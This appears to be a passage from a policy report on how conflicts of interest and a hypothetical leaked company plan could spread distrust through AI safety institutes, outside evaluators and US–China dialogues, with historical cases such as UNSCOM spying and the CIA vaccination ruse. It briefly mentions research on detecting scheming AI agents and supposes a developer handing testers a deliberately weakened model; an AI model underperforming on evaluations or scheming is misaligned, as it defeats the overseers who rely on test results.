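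Reich didn't name the law, but his description fits the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities and many non-profits but not ordinary companies. Under it, OpenAI could not lend the institute an engineer, but a non-profit could, and some of the non-profit's money might come from a donor with shares in a developer. Nothing suggests that this happened in Reich's case. He later became affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, which runs Track II dialogues on AI, so a list of links between the institutes and the dialogues would probably include him.

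### The Alignment Project

Developers give money to the Alignment Project, a fund the British institute runs for outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and grew to £27 million in February 2026.

| Company | Contribution | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits | July 2025 |
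| Anthropic | No sum published | July 2025 |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | February 2026 |
| Microsoft | No sum published | February 2026 |

The first two rows come from the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the others from its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources.

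The institute has £66 million a year in funding for its own work, and the Alignment Project's grants go to researchers elsewhere, so OpenAI is not paying the people who test its models. But the companies' contributions give the institute more influence in the field. At the launch, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued that relying so heavily on corporate partners raised questions about independence.

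In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. But each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

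OpenAI denies having any influence. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. The timing supports this, because OpenAI announced its grant five months after the application deadline. Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so they could have scored proposals in the first round, but it is unclear whether either did.

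The fund's advisory board includes Sydney Levine, whom the government lists as a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, the OpenAI board member whose company role was missing from the Singapore conference's list. Both government announcements also omit that role and give only his post at Carnegie Mellon University, though Transformer mentioned OpenAI. OpenAI wasn't a funder when Kolter joined the advisory board, but seven months later it was, and the government still described him the same way. After a scandal at OpenAI, many readers would ask why the government hadn't updated his description.

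Yoshua Bengio is also on the board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the first 60 grants. The grant pays for technical research at LawZero. Neither announcement says that the board picks the winners, so the award may be entirely proper. But Bengio also helped convene the first International Dialogues on AI Safety, so someone hostile to the dialogues could draw another misleading link between them and OpenAI's money.

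### Outside evaluators

Private groups also test models, both for developers and for governments. For the first AI safety summit in 2023, the British institute showed officials work by METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, and by Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. It also worked with the company Faculty AI on ways to break safeguards. If people came to distrust one of these groups, they might also begin to doubt the governments that had used its work.

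METR has said that it accepts free model access and computing credits from developers but no payment for its evaluations. Its funding comes mainly from donations, including some from Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor who also helped fund the dialogues. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, that METR might lose a paying customer by giving a poor evaluation. But METR still needs access to developers' models, which they can withhold as easily as a fee.

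Access can also come with conditions on what the tester publishes. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it some of the model's private reasoning and answered a list of sensitive questions about the model's training. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public report. METR disclosed these terms in the report and added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Readers still couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes. Giving up some independence to learn more about the model seems reasonable, but it would look much worse if OpenAI turned out to have been hiding something.

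Apollo has received money that comes partly from developers. It was one of 11 organisations that shared more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo's grant was for building tools that detect scheming by AI agents, not for testing anyone's model. Faculty AI also received a grant from the fund. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' industry body, took over when Meridian announced that it was closing. Grants from the fund are therefore more closely tied to developers now than they were in 2024, even though the money comes from the same sources. It is less clear what Apollo charges developers for its evaluations, if anything.

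Charnock and colleagues argue that governments and the public would trust outside tests more if evaluators had deeper access and more time. For example, keeping older models available would let another group repeat a test, making it harder for a developer to publicise only its best results. They concede that deeper access raises the risk of leaks. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry information from one to another. This would seriously concern a company that already suspected a competitor of planning to attack it.

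### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. The problems were unpublished, so models could not already have learned the answers, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

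Many of the mathematicians had not known about the partnership. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on the forum LessWrong, and the complaint spread quickly. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, but it hadn't done so consistently and hadn't named the lab. Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

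OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Epoch then published the terms, under which OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was setting aside 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that it could check whether a model did worse on those. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The score looked bad for OpenAI but didn't show that anyone had cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December and given it more computing power.

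Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. Contributors were angry that they learned who the sponsor was only after doing the work, and outsiders doubted the score because it depended on a promise they couldn't check. Government testing partly avoids the secrecy about sponsors, since the access agreements and OpenAI's grant are public. But outsiders can't check the companies' promise not to log the British tests either.

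### How results reach other institutes

Few governments can test a frontier model before its release, so the others depend on those few for an independent view. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, the British institute was the only government body outside America with access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

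Institutes also share results and methods through formal agreements. Britain and America agreed in April 2024 to test models together. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to share information about AI capabilities and risks, exchange testing practices and do joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Private testers can also share results with these institutes. According to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, a partnership with the American institute would let developers have a model tested once and choose to share the results with institutes around the world. This avoids much duplicated work, but several governments could repeat the same mistake.

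Suppose the British institute finds that a new model cannot break into a power company's network. Australian officials, who have no access of their own, rely on this finding when they advise power companies at home. Then the invented memo leaks, and officials learn that the developer gave the British a deliberately weakened model. The Australian advice is wrong, although nobody at either institute did anything improper. Officials in both countries would have to review every earlier result on that company's models and perhaps warn others who had used those results.

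If the memo revealed only the plan and nothing about the tests, the test results might be sound, but partners could still start to doubt them because a former employee of the company had been on the British team. An institute with its own access could resolve much of this doubt by repeating the test, provided the developer kept the old model available. The British institute makes this easier by publishing Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests, so that others can check the code for faults, although the most sensitive test questions are secret.

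The American government can also affect what its partners can test. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the British institute access beforehand, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that in October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all of them. While its testers lacked access to a model, Britain would have to rely on American results, as smaller countries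 already rely on Britain's.

Beijing has even less information, because it has no comparable access to American models. Reich saw good arguments both for limiting the institutes' network to democracies, which would leave China out, and for opening it to any government that wanted to share the science of testing. He wanted public institutes to be more than tools of geopolitics. But the American institute's agreements now list a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among their purposes. A Chinese official who read that might distrust the American results even if no company had a hidden plan.

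## How would suspicion pass from one company to a whole channel?

Nobody can repeat a conversation to check it, the way officials can sometimes repeat a suspect test of a model. Suppose a professor in Beijing had attended three closed meetings on containing advanced AI with two researchers from the company in the invented memo. After the leak, she would have to rely mostly on memory to work out why they had been there.

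### What a tie might mean

She might conclude that the researchers knew about the plan. Or she might think they knew nothing, but carried home information that helped those who knew about the plan. She might also suspect that the company sent them because two sincere safety researchers made it look cooperative. In the last two cases the researchers could be honest and guilty of nothing, but she might still not want to meet them again.

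A researcher who wanted to prove that he hadn't known about the plan would need the company's internal records, such as the list of people who received the memo. He probably couldn't publish them, because employees sign confidentiality agreements and the company's lawyers would tell everyone to stay quiet. If the company released the records itself, readers would have to trust the people who had hidden the plan. His behaviour at the meetings wouldn't help much either, because the Chatham House rule stops others from quoting him by name, and someone who knew about the plan would have said the same reassuring things.

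It is even harder to rule out that the employee brought useful information home. An employee who writes a summary for colleagues breaks no rule and does what the organisers hoped for. Perhaps a Chinese expert mentioned that engineers at the country's largest data centres would need weeks to recover from a serious intrusion. The employee might have put this in a trip report as an argument for better security, and someone planning the attack might have found the report a year later. Almost every employee who attends such a meeting brings back information, so people would argue about whether anyone misused it, and only the company's files could settle that.

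In their guide, Guest and colleagues advised organisers to set rules against sharing technical specifics and to prefer conceptual topics. They were worried that participants would spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, but these rules would also leave less for an attacker to find in the trip reports.

Facts about the researcher can't disprove that the company used him to look cooperative, because that depends on the company's motives. It would help to know who decided to send him, and whether the company mentioned the talks when seeking officials' goodwill. Confidentiality is a partial defence, since a company gets no public credit for attending a meeting the public doesn't know about. But organisers sometimes brief governments, as they did before the Geneva talks in 2023, and the company may have cared most about its reputation with governments.

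People without ties to AI developers can also decide to stop lending their names to a dialogue. The American digital rights group EFF (2013) resigned from the Global Network Initiative, a joint body of technology companies and human rights groups, after revelations about US National Security Agency surveillance. Secret government orders prevented the companies from telling other members what they knew. EFF concluded that it could no longer sign joint statements with the companies, whether or not it believed they were lying.

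How plausible a suspicion is depends on the tie. An adviser might have seen strategy documents. An academic with a research grant is much less likely to have seen them, but the company could have listed the academic's university as a partner to impress a regulator.

Guest and colleagues advised organisers to make sure participants understand how little influence some of them have over their employers. Otherwise trust may suffer when a company does something its own researcher argued against at the meeting. This is good advice for ordinary disappointments, such as a company releasing a model too early. It would help less after a hidden plan came out, because the Chinese side would be upset about the concealment. Still, if the professor already knew that one of the researchers was junior, she would find it easier to believe he hadn't been told.

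### A room of 20 people

A calculation with invented numbers shows how doubts about individuals add up to doubts about a meeting. Twenty people attend, and after the leak the professor estimates the probability that each of them had known about the plan.

| Participants | Chance that each one knew | Chance that at least one in the group knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2 employees of the company | 20% | 36% |
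| 3 advisers to the company | 5% | 14% |
| 5 people with grants from the company | 2% | 10% |
| 10 people without ties | 0.5% | 5% |

People with no known ties to the company still fall under some suspicion, because any of them could have heard a rumour from a friend there or have a tie that nobody mentioned.

If the chances are independent, so that learning whether one person knew wouldn't change her estimate for anyone else, she can multiply the chances that each person did not know: 0.8² × 0.95³ × 0.98⁵ × 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.47. There is therefore about a 53% chance that at least one person in the room knew, even though she thinks each of them individually probably didn't.

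Leaving out the two employees would bring most of the improvement, lowering the chance to about 26%. Leaving out the three advisers as well would lower it to 14%. For a meeting of 20 people with no ties to frontier AI developers, it would be about 10%.

But that depends heavily on the 20%. A company would tell as few people as possible about a plan like this, and researchers who regularly meet Chinese experts might be among the last to hear. If the professor put the employees at 2% each, the figure for the full room would be only 29%, and leaving them out would lower it to 26%. The convenor would lose two of its best-informed participants for a reduction of three percentage points. The case for leaving out a head of policy who reports to the chief executive would be much stronger than for an ordinary researcher.

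If the ties are secret, the professor has read that some participants worked for the company, advised it or took its money, but she doesn't know which ones. She can only suspect everyone at the average, 3.5%. That is seven times what an untied person would face if ties were disclosed, and less than a fifth of what an employee would face. The chance for the room barely changes. It is 51% if she treats each person as a separate 3.5% risk, and it stays at 53% if she knows how many people are in each group but not their names. So disclosure mostly moves suspicion from untied people to tied people, while separation reduces the total.

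The professor may be able to tell the groups apart, but the officials who decide whether she can travel to the next meeting may not. Guest and colleagues suggested announcing only some participants' names, as a compromise between credibility and candour. After a scandal, outsiders would probably be most suspicious of the unnamed participants, whether or not they had ties to a developer.

The chance that at least one person knew of the plan is also a poor guide to how people feel about large meetings. If a conference had 106 participants, like Singapore's, and each had no ties and a 0.5% chance of having known, the chance that at least one knew would be 41%. Hardly anyone would stay away for that reason. Participants would want to know whether the people they had confided in were involved. The chance that anyone at all knew probably matters most in small meetings, where everyone hears what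 everyone else says.

This arithmetic doesn't cover the fear that someone carried information back to their company without meaning any harm. The professor might put the chance of that close to 100% for each employee, so a single employee in the room would be enough to raise this fear.

### When one person's knowledge is a clue to another's

The two employees' chances of having known are unlikely to be independent, since both depend on how widely the company's leaders shared the plan. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the leaders told staff outside their inner circle, and that if they did, each of the two employees had an 80% chance of hearing about it. Each employee still has a 20% chance of having known, but the chance that at least one of them knew falls from 36% to 24%, because they now tend to know or not know together. The chance that at least one person in the whole room knew falls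 from 53% to 44%.

This link makes a scandal less likely but worse when it happens. If an investigator proved that one employee knew, the professor should raise her estimate for the other from 20% to 80%. If the chances were independent, she would have no reason to change it. Convincing evidence that one employee did not know should lower her estimate for the other to 5%, which would partly clear the colleague too, provided someone was free to publish the evidence.

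If the individual chances stay the same, correlation can't lower the figure for the room below 20%, the chance for a single employee. It could also raise the figure to as much as 70%, but only if the leaders never told more than one participant. That would be strange, though perhaps not for a company that wanted exactly one informed person at the talks.

Doubts about the convenor would affect everyone's chances at once. If the professor found out that one supposedly untied participant held shares in the company, she would probably wonder about the others. If each untied person's chance rose from 0.5% to 2%, the chance for a meeting of 20 untied people would rise from 10% to 33%. Keeping tied people out therefore reduces suspicion only to the extent that others believe the convenor found all the ties.

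### How scandals have spread between organisations

Nobody has measured how suspicion spreads through an AI dialogue. The closest research examines which innocent people and companies customers, investors, lenders and employers turn against after someone else's misconduct.

*Undeserved Loss* (Jonsson, Greve and Fujiwara-Greve, 2009) studied Swedish mutual fund companies after the press reported wrongdoing at Skandia, a large insurer that also sold funds, measuring lost trust by customers' withdrawals. Customers also took money out of companies that had done nothing wrong, particularly those that resembled Skandia. They could not see inside these companies, and they didn't need proof of wrongdoing to withdraw their money. A participant in a safety dialogue can likewise decline the next invitation without proof.

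Resemblance may matter even more when the wrongdoer is an AI. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI system's immoral act made people think worse of AI systems in general. The study did not ask about the companies that build these systems or their employees.

Shared directors are a closer parallel to the overlapping roles in AI safety. Kang (2008), in *Director interlocks and spillover effects of reputational penalties from financial reporting fraud*, studied 30 American companies accused of accounting fraud and 244 other companies that shared a director with one of them. Kang compared the linked companies' share price movements with their expected normal movements and found a significant loss at 45 of them (18.4%). Some of those losses would be expected by chance in 244 tests, and more than four-fifths of the linked companies had no significant loss.

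The loss was more likely if the shared director chaired the linked company's audit or governance committee, which are supposed to catch such misconduct. It was less likely if outsiders could see that the company was well governed. Lei and Song similarly found that companies sharing a director with a fraudulent company paid more to borrow and faced stricter loan terms after the fraud came out, but the effect was weaker if they had been well governed beforehand. If dialogues work the same way, an adviser to the exposed company would do more damage by chairing the committee that picks the participants than by attending as one of 20.

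Suspicion can also spread to people who merely worked with a suspect. In the early 1950s, Hollywood studios blacklisted about 300 actors, writers and others as suspected communists. Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010) summarises a study by Pontikes, Negro and Rao of artists who were not on the list. An artist's chances of finding work fell by 13% if they had worked with someone on the list, even if they had done so before the list existed. The drop was 20% for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer.

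Fame gave artists little protection. Those who had appeared in a top-ten film were 16% less likely to find work after a co-worker was blacklisted, compared with 10% for similar artists in less successful films and 9% for Oscar winners. A studio could avoid hiring an actor it didn't think was a communist because it worried about what others would think. A Chinese official could likewise trust an American participant completely and still avoid the next meeting, because a superior might ask about it.

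Leaving the company early might not protect people from suspicion either. In *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017) used a large executive search firm's data on 2,034 executives. Some had left companies before financial misconduct began there and were never implicated in it. When they changed jobs, they earned less than otherwise similar executives. The gap was larger for people who had worked in finance or held senior posts, and for more recent misconduct.

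Groysberg and colleagues suggest that a new employer can check an executive's background, find that they are innocent, and still offer less, because competitors haven't seen the result and still have doubts. This explanation applies well to confidential talks. A convenor might satisfy itself that a former employee of the exposed company had known nothing, but another convenor, or a ministry in Beijing, would have to make its own check. Employers can respond to doubt by offering a lower salary, while a convenor can only decide whether to invite someone, though it could perhaps give them a smaller role.

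A connection can also lose its value without anyone suspecting the connected person. *Guilty by Political Association* (2025) examined American companies connected to members of Congress between 1992 and 2018. After the press first reported a scandal about the politician, the connected companies lost market value relative to others. Part of the loss was reputational, and part arose because the politician was less able to do them favours. Similarly, researchers at an AI company under investigation might no longer be able to speak freely or get their proposals in front of its leaders, and a Chinese expert could stop meeting them for that reason alone.

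### When rivals gain

A scandal hurts only some of those who resemble the culprit. Ivana Naumovska and Dovev Lavie followed 242 American software companies from 1991 to 2001, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission took 16 enforcement actions for misleading accounts. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain*, an accused company lost about 31% of its market value over three days, after allowing for its expected return, and the other companies lost about 2% on average.

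The losses were larger for companies whose products were more similar to the accused company's, but only up to a point. Beyond that, investors began to expect customers to switch away from the accused company, and the losses shrank. The five or six closest competitors, out of an average of about 76, gained. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the close competitors, while less sophisticated institutions such as banks and insurers did not. Naumovska and Lavie think less expert investors were largely responsible for the guilt by association.

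AI companies have also gained from each other's trouble. In February 2026 OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day. That weekend Anthropic's Claude became the most popular app in Apple's American store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). OpenAI had announced the deal itself, so no secret had been exposed, but many users clearly saw a difference between two American companies with very similar products.

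Dialogues might compete in a similar way. If Chinese institutions left a series that included the exposed company's staff, they might put more effort into one run by former officials or by a university. The most informed participants would be best placed to tell the two apart, much as the hedge funds were. However, a new dialogue needs years to build trust, while switching apps takes a minute. It would also still need people who understand frontier models, and the obvious replacements for the exposed company's researchers work at other American developers. Officials in Beijing might see much less difference between two American companies than an app user in California does.

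### Company ties or nationality?

Company ties might hardly matter. If an American company's plan to disable Chinese data centres became public, Chinese participants might distrust all the Americans, including historians and retired diplomats who had never taken money from a developer. Removing the participants with company ties would then change little.

The best evidence for this objection comes from the American stock market. Naumovska and Zajac (2022), in *How Inductive and Deductive Generalization Shape the Guilt-by-Association Phenomenon Among Firms*, distinguish two ways people come to blame innocent companies. People may generalize from the facts of one case to similar companies, or they may start from what they already believe about a group. To separate the two, Naumovska and Zajac studied companies that had gone public through a reverse merger, in which a private company merges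 with a listed shell company.

Between 2006 and 2016, the regulator took action against 491 companies that had listed through reverse mergers, of which 282 were American and 126 Chinese. INSEAD Knowledge's *When American Firms Misbehave, Chinese Companies Pay the Price* reports that innocent companies that had also used reverse mergers lost an average of 0.175% of their value in the three days around an accusation. Innocent Chinese companies lost 0.272% and the others 0.149%, whatever the nationality of the accused company. Chinese companies that had listed in the ordinary way also lost value, even though they didn't share the reverse merger with the accused. Among companies that used reverse mergers, the Chinese ones had higher-quality financial reporting than the American ones, so worse accounting can't explain their larger losses.

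These losses are small, and investors who had never met a company's managers had little to judge it by except its nationality and listing method. People who have attended the same dialogue for years know much more about each other. But a prejudiced investor loses money when the price recovers, while a Chinese official loses very little by avoiding an innocent American.

Innocent Chinese companies lost more from an accusation when American newspapers had just published more negative than positive articles about China. By analogy, a leak during a trade dispute might harm a dialogue much more than the same leak in a calm month.

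Innocent companies as a group lost only 0.026% when the accused company was Chinese, compared with 0.224% when it was not. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that investors treated a Chinese company's misconduct as a Chinese problem, especially after negative coverage of China, and worried less about reverse mergers in general. If Beijing reacted to the memo in the same way, it would treat the plan as an American problem. It would then suspect an American academic even if he had no grant from the company, and might not suspect a British academic who had one.

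The United States and China suspect each other even without a scandal. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. Chinese officials say they care more about practical uses of AI than about building a system that matches people at every intellectual task, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a suspicion among American experts that this is a cover for a secret programme.

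Existing suspicion could make the leak more or less damaging. A Chinese official might take the memo as proof of what everyone in the ministry already believed. But people who expect bad faith have sometimes kept talking anyway, like the American at the military AI talks in Thailand who assumed someone in the room was collecting information on the Americans.

Suppose instead that only nationality mattered in the 20-person example, and that all 20 participants were American. If the professor gives each of them a 5% chance of having known (another invented number), the chance that at least one knew is 64%. Removing the two employees lowers it only to 60%, and replacing them with two Americans who have no ties leaves it at 64%. In this case, inviting people from other countries would reduce suspicion more than checking participants' finances.

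The Chinese side would probably be suspicious of both nationality and company ties. Nationality may determine how worried it is in general, while company ties determine which people it wants to stop meeting. The two suspicions could also reinforce each other if Beijing assumed that a large American company would never attempt such a plan without Washington's approval, because a tie to the company would then look like a tie to the American government.

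After a real leak, it would be hard to tell whether people were distrusted for their company ties or their nationality, because the leading Western developers are mostly American and so are many of the people with ties to them. The most informative cases would be Americans without company ties and people from other countries who have them. If a Chinese institution kept inviting a retired American diplomat but dropped a Canadian adviser to the exposed company, company ties would be the better explanation. The opposite choice would point to nationality. One or two cases wouldn't settle it, since people also drop out because of illness, visa problems or a change of job.

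Convenors could also compare whole channels to see whether distrust follows company ties or nationality. If it follows company ties, talks among former officials, such as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, would continue while a series full of company staff stopped, whereas both would suffer if it follows nationality. But if both stopped in the same week as a new round of export controls, the controls might be the cause rather than the leak. A hidden plan at a European or Canadian developer would be a clearer test, because Chinese participants would have a company to distrust but no new reason to distrust Americans.

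Researchers could test whether suspicion follows company ties without waiting for a real leak. They could describe imaginary participants to Chinese experts, randomly varying each person's nationality and company ties, and ask whom the experts would still agree to meet after a scandal. If company ties matter, then within each nationality the experts should be least willing to meet employees, more willing to meet advisers, and more willing still to meet people with grants. Experts may say they are more willing in a survey than they would be with a ministry watching, but this would affect the overall level of willingness more than the differences between groups.

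After a real leak, the Chinese side's first requests would also be a clue to what worried its participants. Those worried about company ties would ask the convenor for the names of anyone who had worked for the company or taken its money, while those worried about the United States would ask for an assurance from Washington, which no convenor could give.

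## What happened when hidden agendas were exposed in other fields?

Intelligence agencies have several times hidden a second purpose inside work that other people were doing in good faith. American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop, the CIA ran a vaccination campaign in Pakistan to find Osama bin Laden, and until 1967 it secretly paid student and cultural groups. Journalists uncovered each operation, and people who had known nothing about it had to deal with the consequences. Many Americans also distrusted the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, but mainly because of a funder whose political views were public.

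### UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. The UN had few people who could do this, so governments lent it experts and equipment. An American inspector could therefore report to UNSCOM while still working for the US government.

On 6 January 1999, as Lynch reported in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999), American and UN sources said that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to listen to the units protecting Saddam Hussein. The Washington Post reported the same day that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had convincing evidence of something similar. But Annan reportedly told senior staff that he knew nothing about it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*

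American officials denied that the aim was to overthrow Saddam. They said inspectors had good reason to eavesdrop on the units guarding him because those units also hid the weapons, according to a news report republished by Global Policy Forum. This was probably true, but it meant the same recordings could help both an inspector and someone planning a coup. Officials soon confirmed that Washington had given UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy the material relevant to weapons but kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam. They said that material had proved of little use, according to a second report, archived by CASI, a group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq.

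UNSCOM's leaders knew about only some of the eavesdropping. In March 1999 Gellman, a Washington Post reporter, described two operations. In the one they knew about, inspectors used commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraqis sent to direct the hiding of weapons. The larger operation was hidden in the remote cameras that UNSCOM used to monitor Iraqi sites. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes the Post's finding that American agents and equipment had been inside the inspection teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

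Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, had responded to the first reports with "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) noted that more than 40 countries were assisting the mission. An inspector lent by a country uninvolved in the eavesdropping could not easily prove that the country had no part in it, and Butler's assurance became less convincing once it emerged how much he might not have known. According to FAIR, an American media watchdog, the American denials had weakened by spring and other news outlets treated the spying as fact. Some experts called it naive to have expected anything else.

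The inspections had stopped before the newspaper reports appeared, so the exposure did not end them. Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991. It later accused UNSCOM of spying, barred its American staff and put a growing number of "presidential sites" off limits. In October 1998 it ended all cooperation, according to CFR's *Iraq Weapons Inspections 1991-1998*. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors before American and British air strikes that December, and they never went back.

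The exposure made it much harder to send UNSCOM back. The Arms Control Association judged in early 1999 that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. It is less clear how much the spying itself contributed to Iraq's earlier behaviour. If Iraqi counterintelligence noticed the eavesdropping, Iraq would have had a real grievance from about 1996, but by then it had been hiding weapons and documents for years.

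The UN then tried to fix the problem of divided loyalty. A panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and using monitoring only to carry out the Security Council's resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN civil servants.

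The new rules had drawbacks. UNMOVIC couldn't share classified information with intelligence agencies, and at first it lacked UNSCOM's freedom to inspect where it liked. Iraq still kept inspectors out until November 2002, then let them in under threat of invasion. The reform may have reassured other governments, but there is little sign that it persuaded Iraq.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

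In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign.

Afridi hired junior health workers and didn't tell them what the campaign was for. They began in March 2011 in a poor part of the city, which made the project look ordinary, and moved to the suburb with the compound a few weeks later. A nurse may have got inside, but it is unclear whether anyone obtained a sample. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

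The Pakistani Taliban had opposed vaccination for years, claiming, for example, that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a real vaccination campaign with a secret American purpose. In June 2012, a Taliban religious edict cited Afridi as a reason to suspect that polio workers were spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, measured how vaccination changed. They used a household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012, and counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw it on the vaccination card. Parents usually decide about the first polio dose within three months of a birth, so children born well before July 2011 served as the comparison group. For children born afterwards, the new suspicion had been present since birth.

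Comparing older and younger children alone would mix up the ruse with anything else that changed in those years. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore also compared districts by their 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties, on the assumption that Taliban claims would reach and persuade more people where that vote was high. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

effect = (change in high-support districts) − (change in low-support districts)

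Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination fell from 50% to 40% in high-support districts and rose from 50% to 52% in low-support ones. The estimated effect would be −12 percentage points. The actual study used the vote share as a continuous measure and adjusted for each child's district, month of birth and age at interview.

For each standard deviation of extra support for the Islamist parties, vaccination fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and 5.4 points for both measles and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. These were large drops, because only 28% to 45% of children in the sample had a recorded first dose, depending on the vaccine. *In Vaccines We Trust* (2022), the published version, reports that vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th.

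That fall is relative to other districts, not for Pakistan as a whole, so the method would miss any loss of trust that affected all districts equally. It also assumes that vaccination rates would otherwise have moved in parallel across districts. That seems reasonable, because the rates for children born before the ruse became public showed no such divergence, and controlling for violence and local economic conditions barely changed the results.

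The decline was greater for girls, which fits the sterilisation rumour. It was also greater where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives or traditional gatherings than where they relied on newspapers and television. The mainstream press had covered the ruse widely, so knowing about it was apparently not enough to deter most parents. The Taliban's version probably deterred more of them, although the data on news sources came from a 2013 survey, after the exposure.

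The study found no sign that health authorities had cut back vaccination drives in the affected districts. Parents there also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors and more likely to use traditional birth attendants. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, a large increase compared with the average of about 0.9. This estimate is less certain than the ones for vaccination because polio cases are rare.

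From July 2012, militants carried out a campaign of violence that, by one count, killed 70 health workers. The CIA's vaccination ruse cannot explain all of these killings, because the Taliban were already fighting the Pakistani state and had other reasons to attack its employees, but it gave them a justification that many people found believable. Most of the vaccinators had no connection with Afridi or the CIA, but they were at risk because they did the job that Afridi's team had pretended to do.

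Some of the trust came back. From mid-2012, vaccination teams brought in religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines, and carried books and videos of religious rulings to show hesitant parents. The effect was weaker among children born after that, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this outreach as one possible reason. According to Motherboard, New Scientist had warned that the ruse might set back global public health by decades. The partial recovery suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for routine vaccination in the areas surveyed. The survey left out the tribal areas with the worst violence.

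In January 2013 the deans of 12 American public health schools protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover. A Pakistani parent had no way to check the pledge. An imam's endorsement was probably more useful, because the parent already trusted the imam.

### Secret CIA money for students and writers

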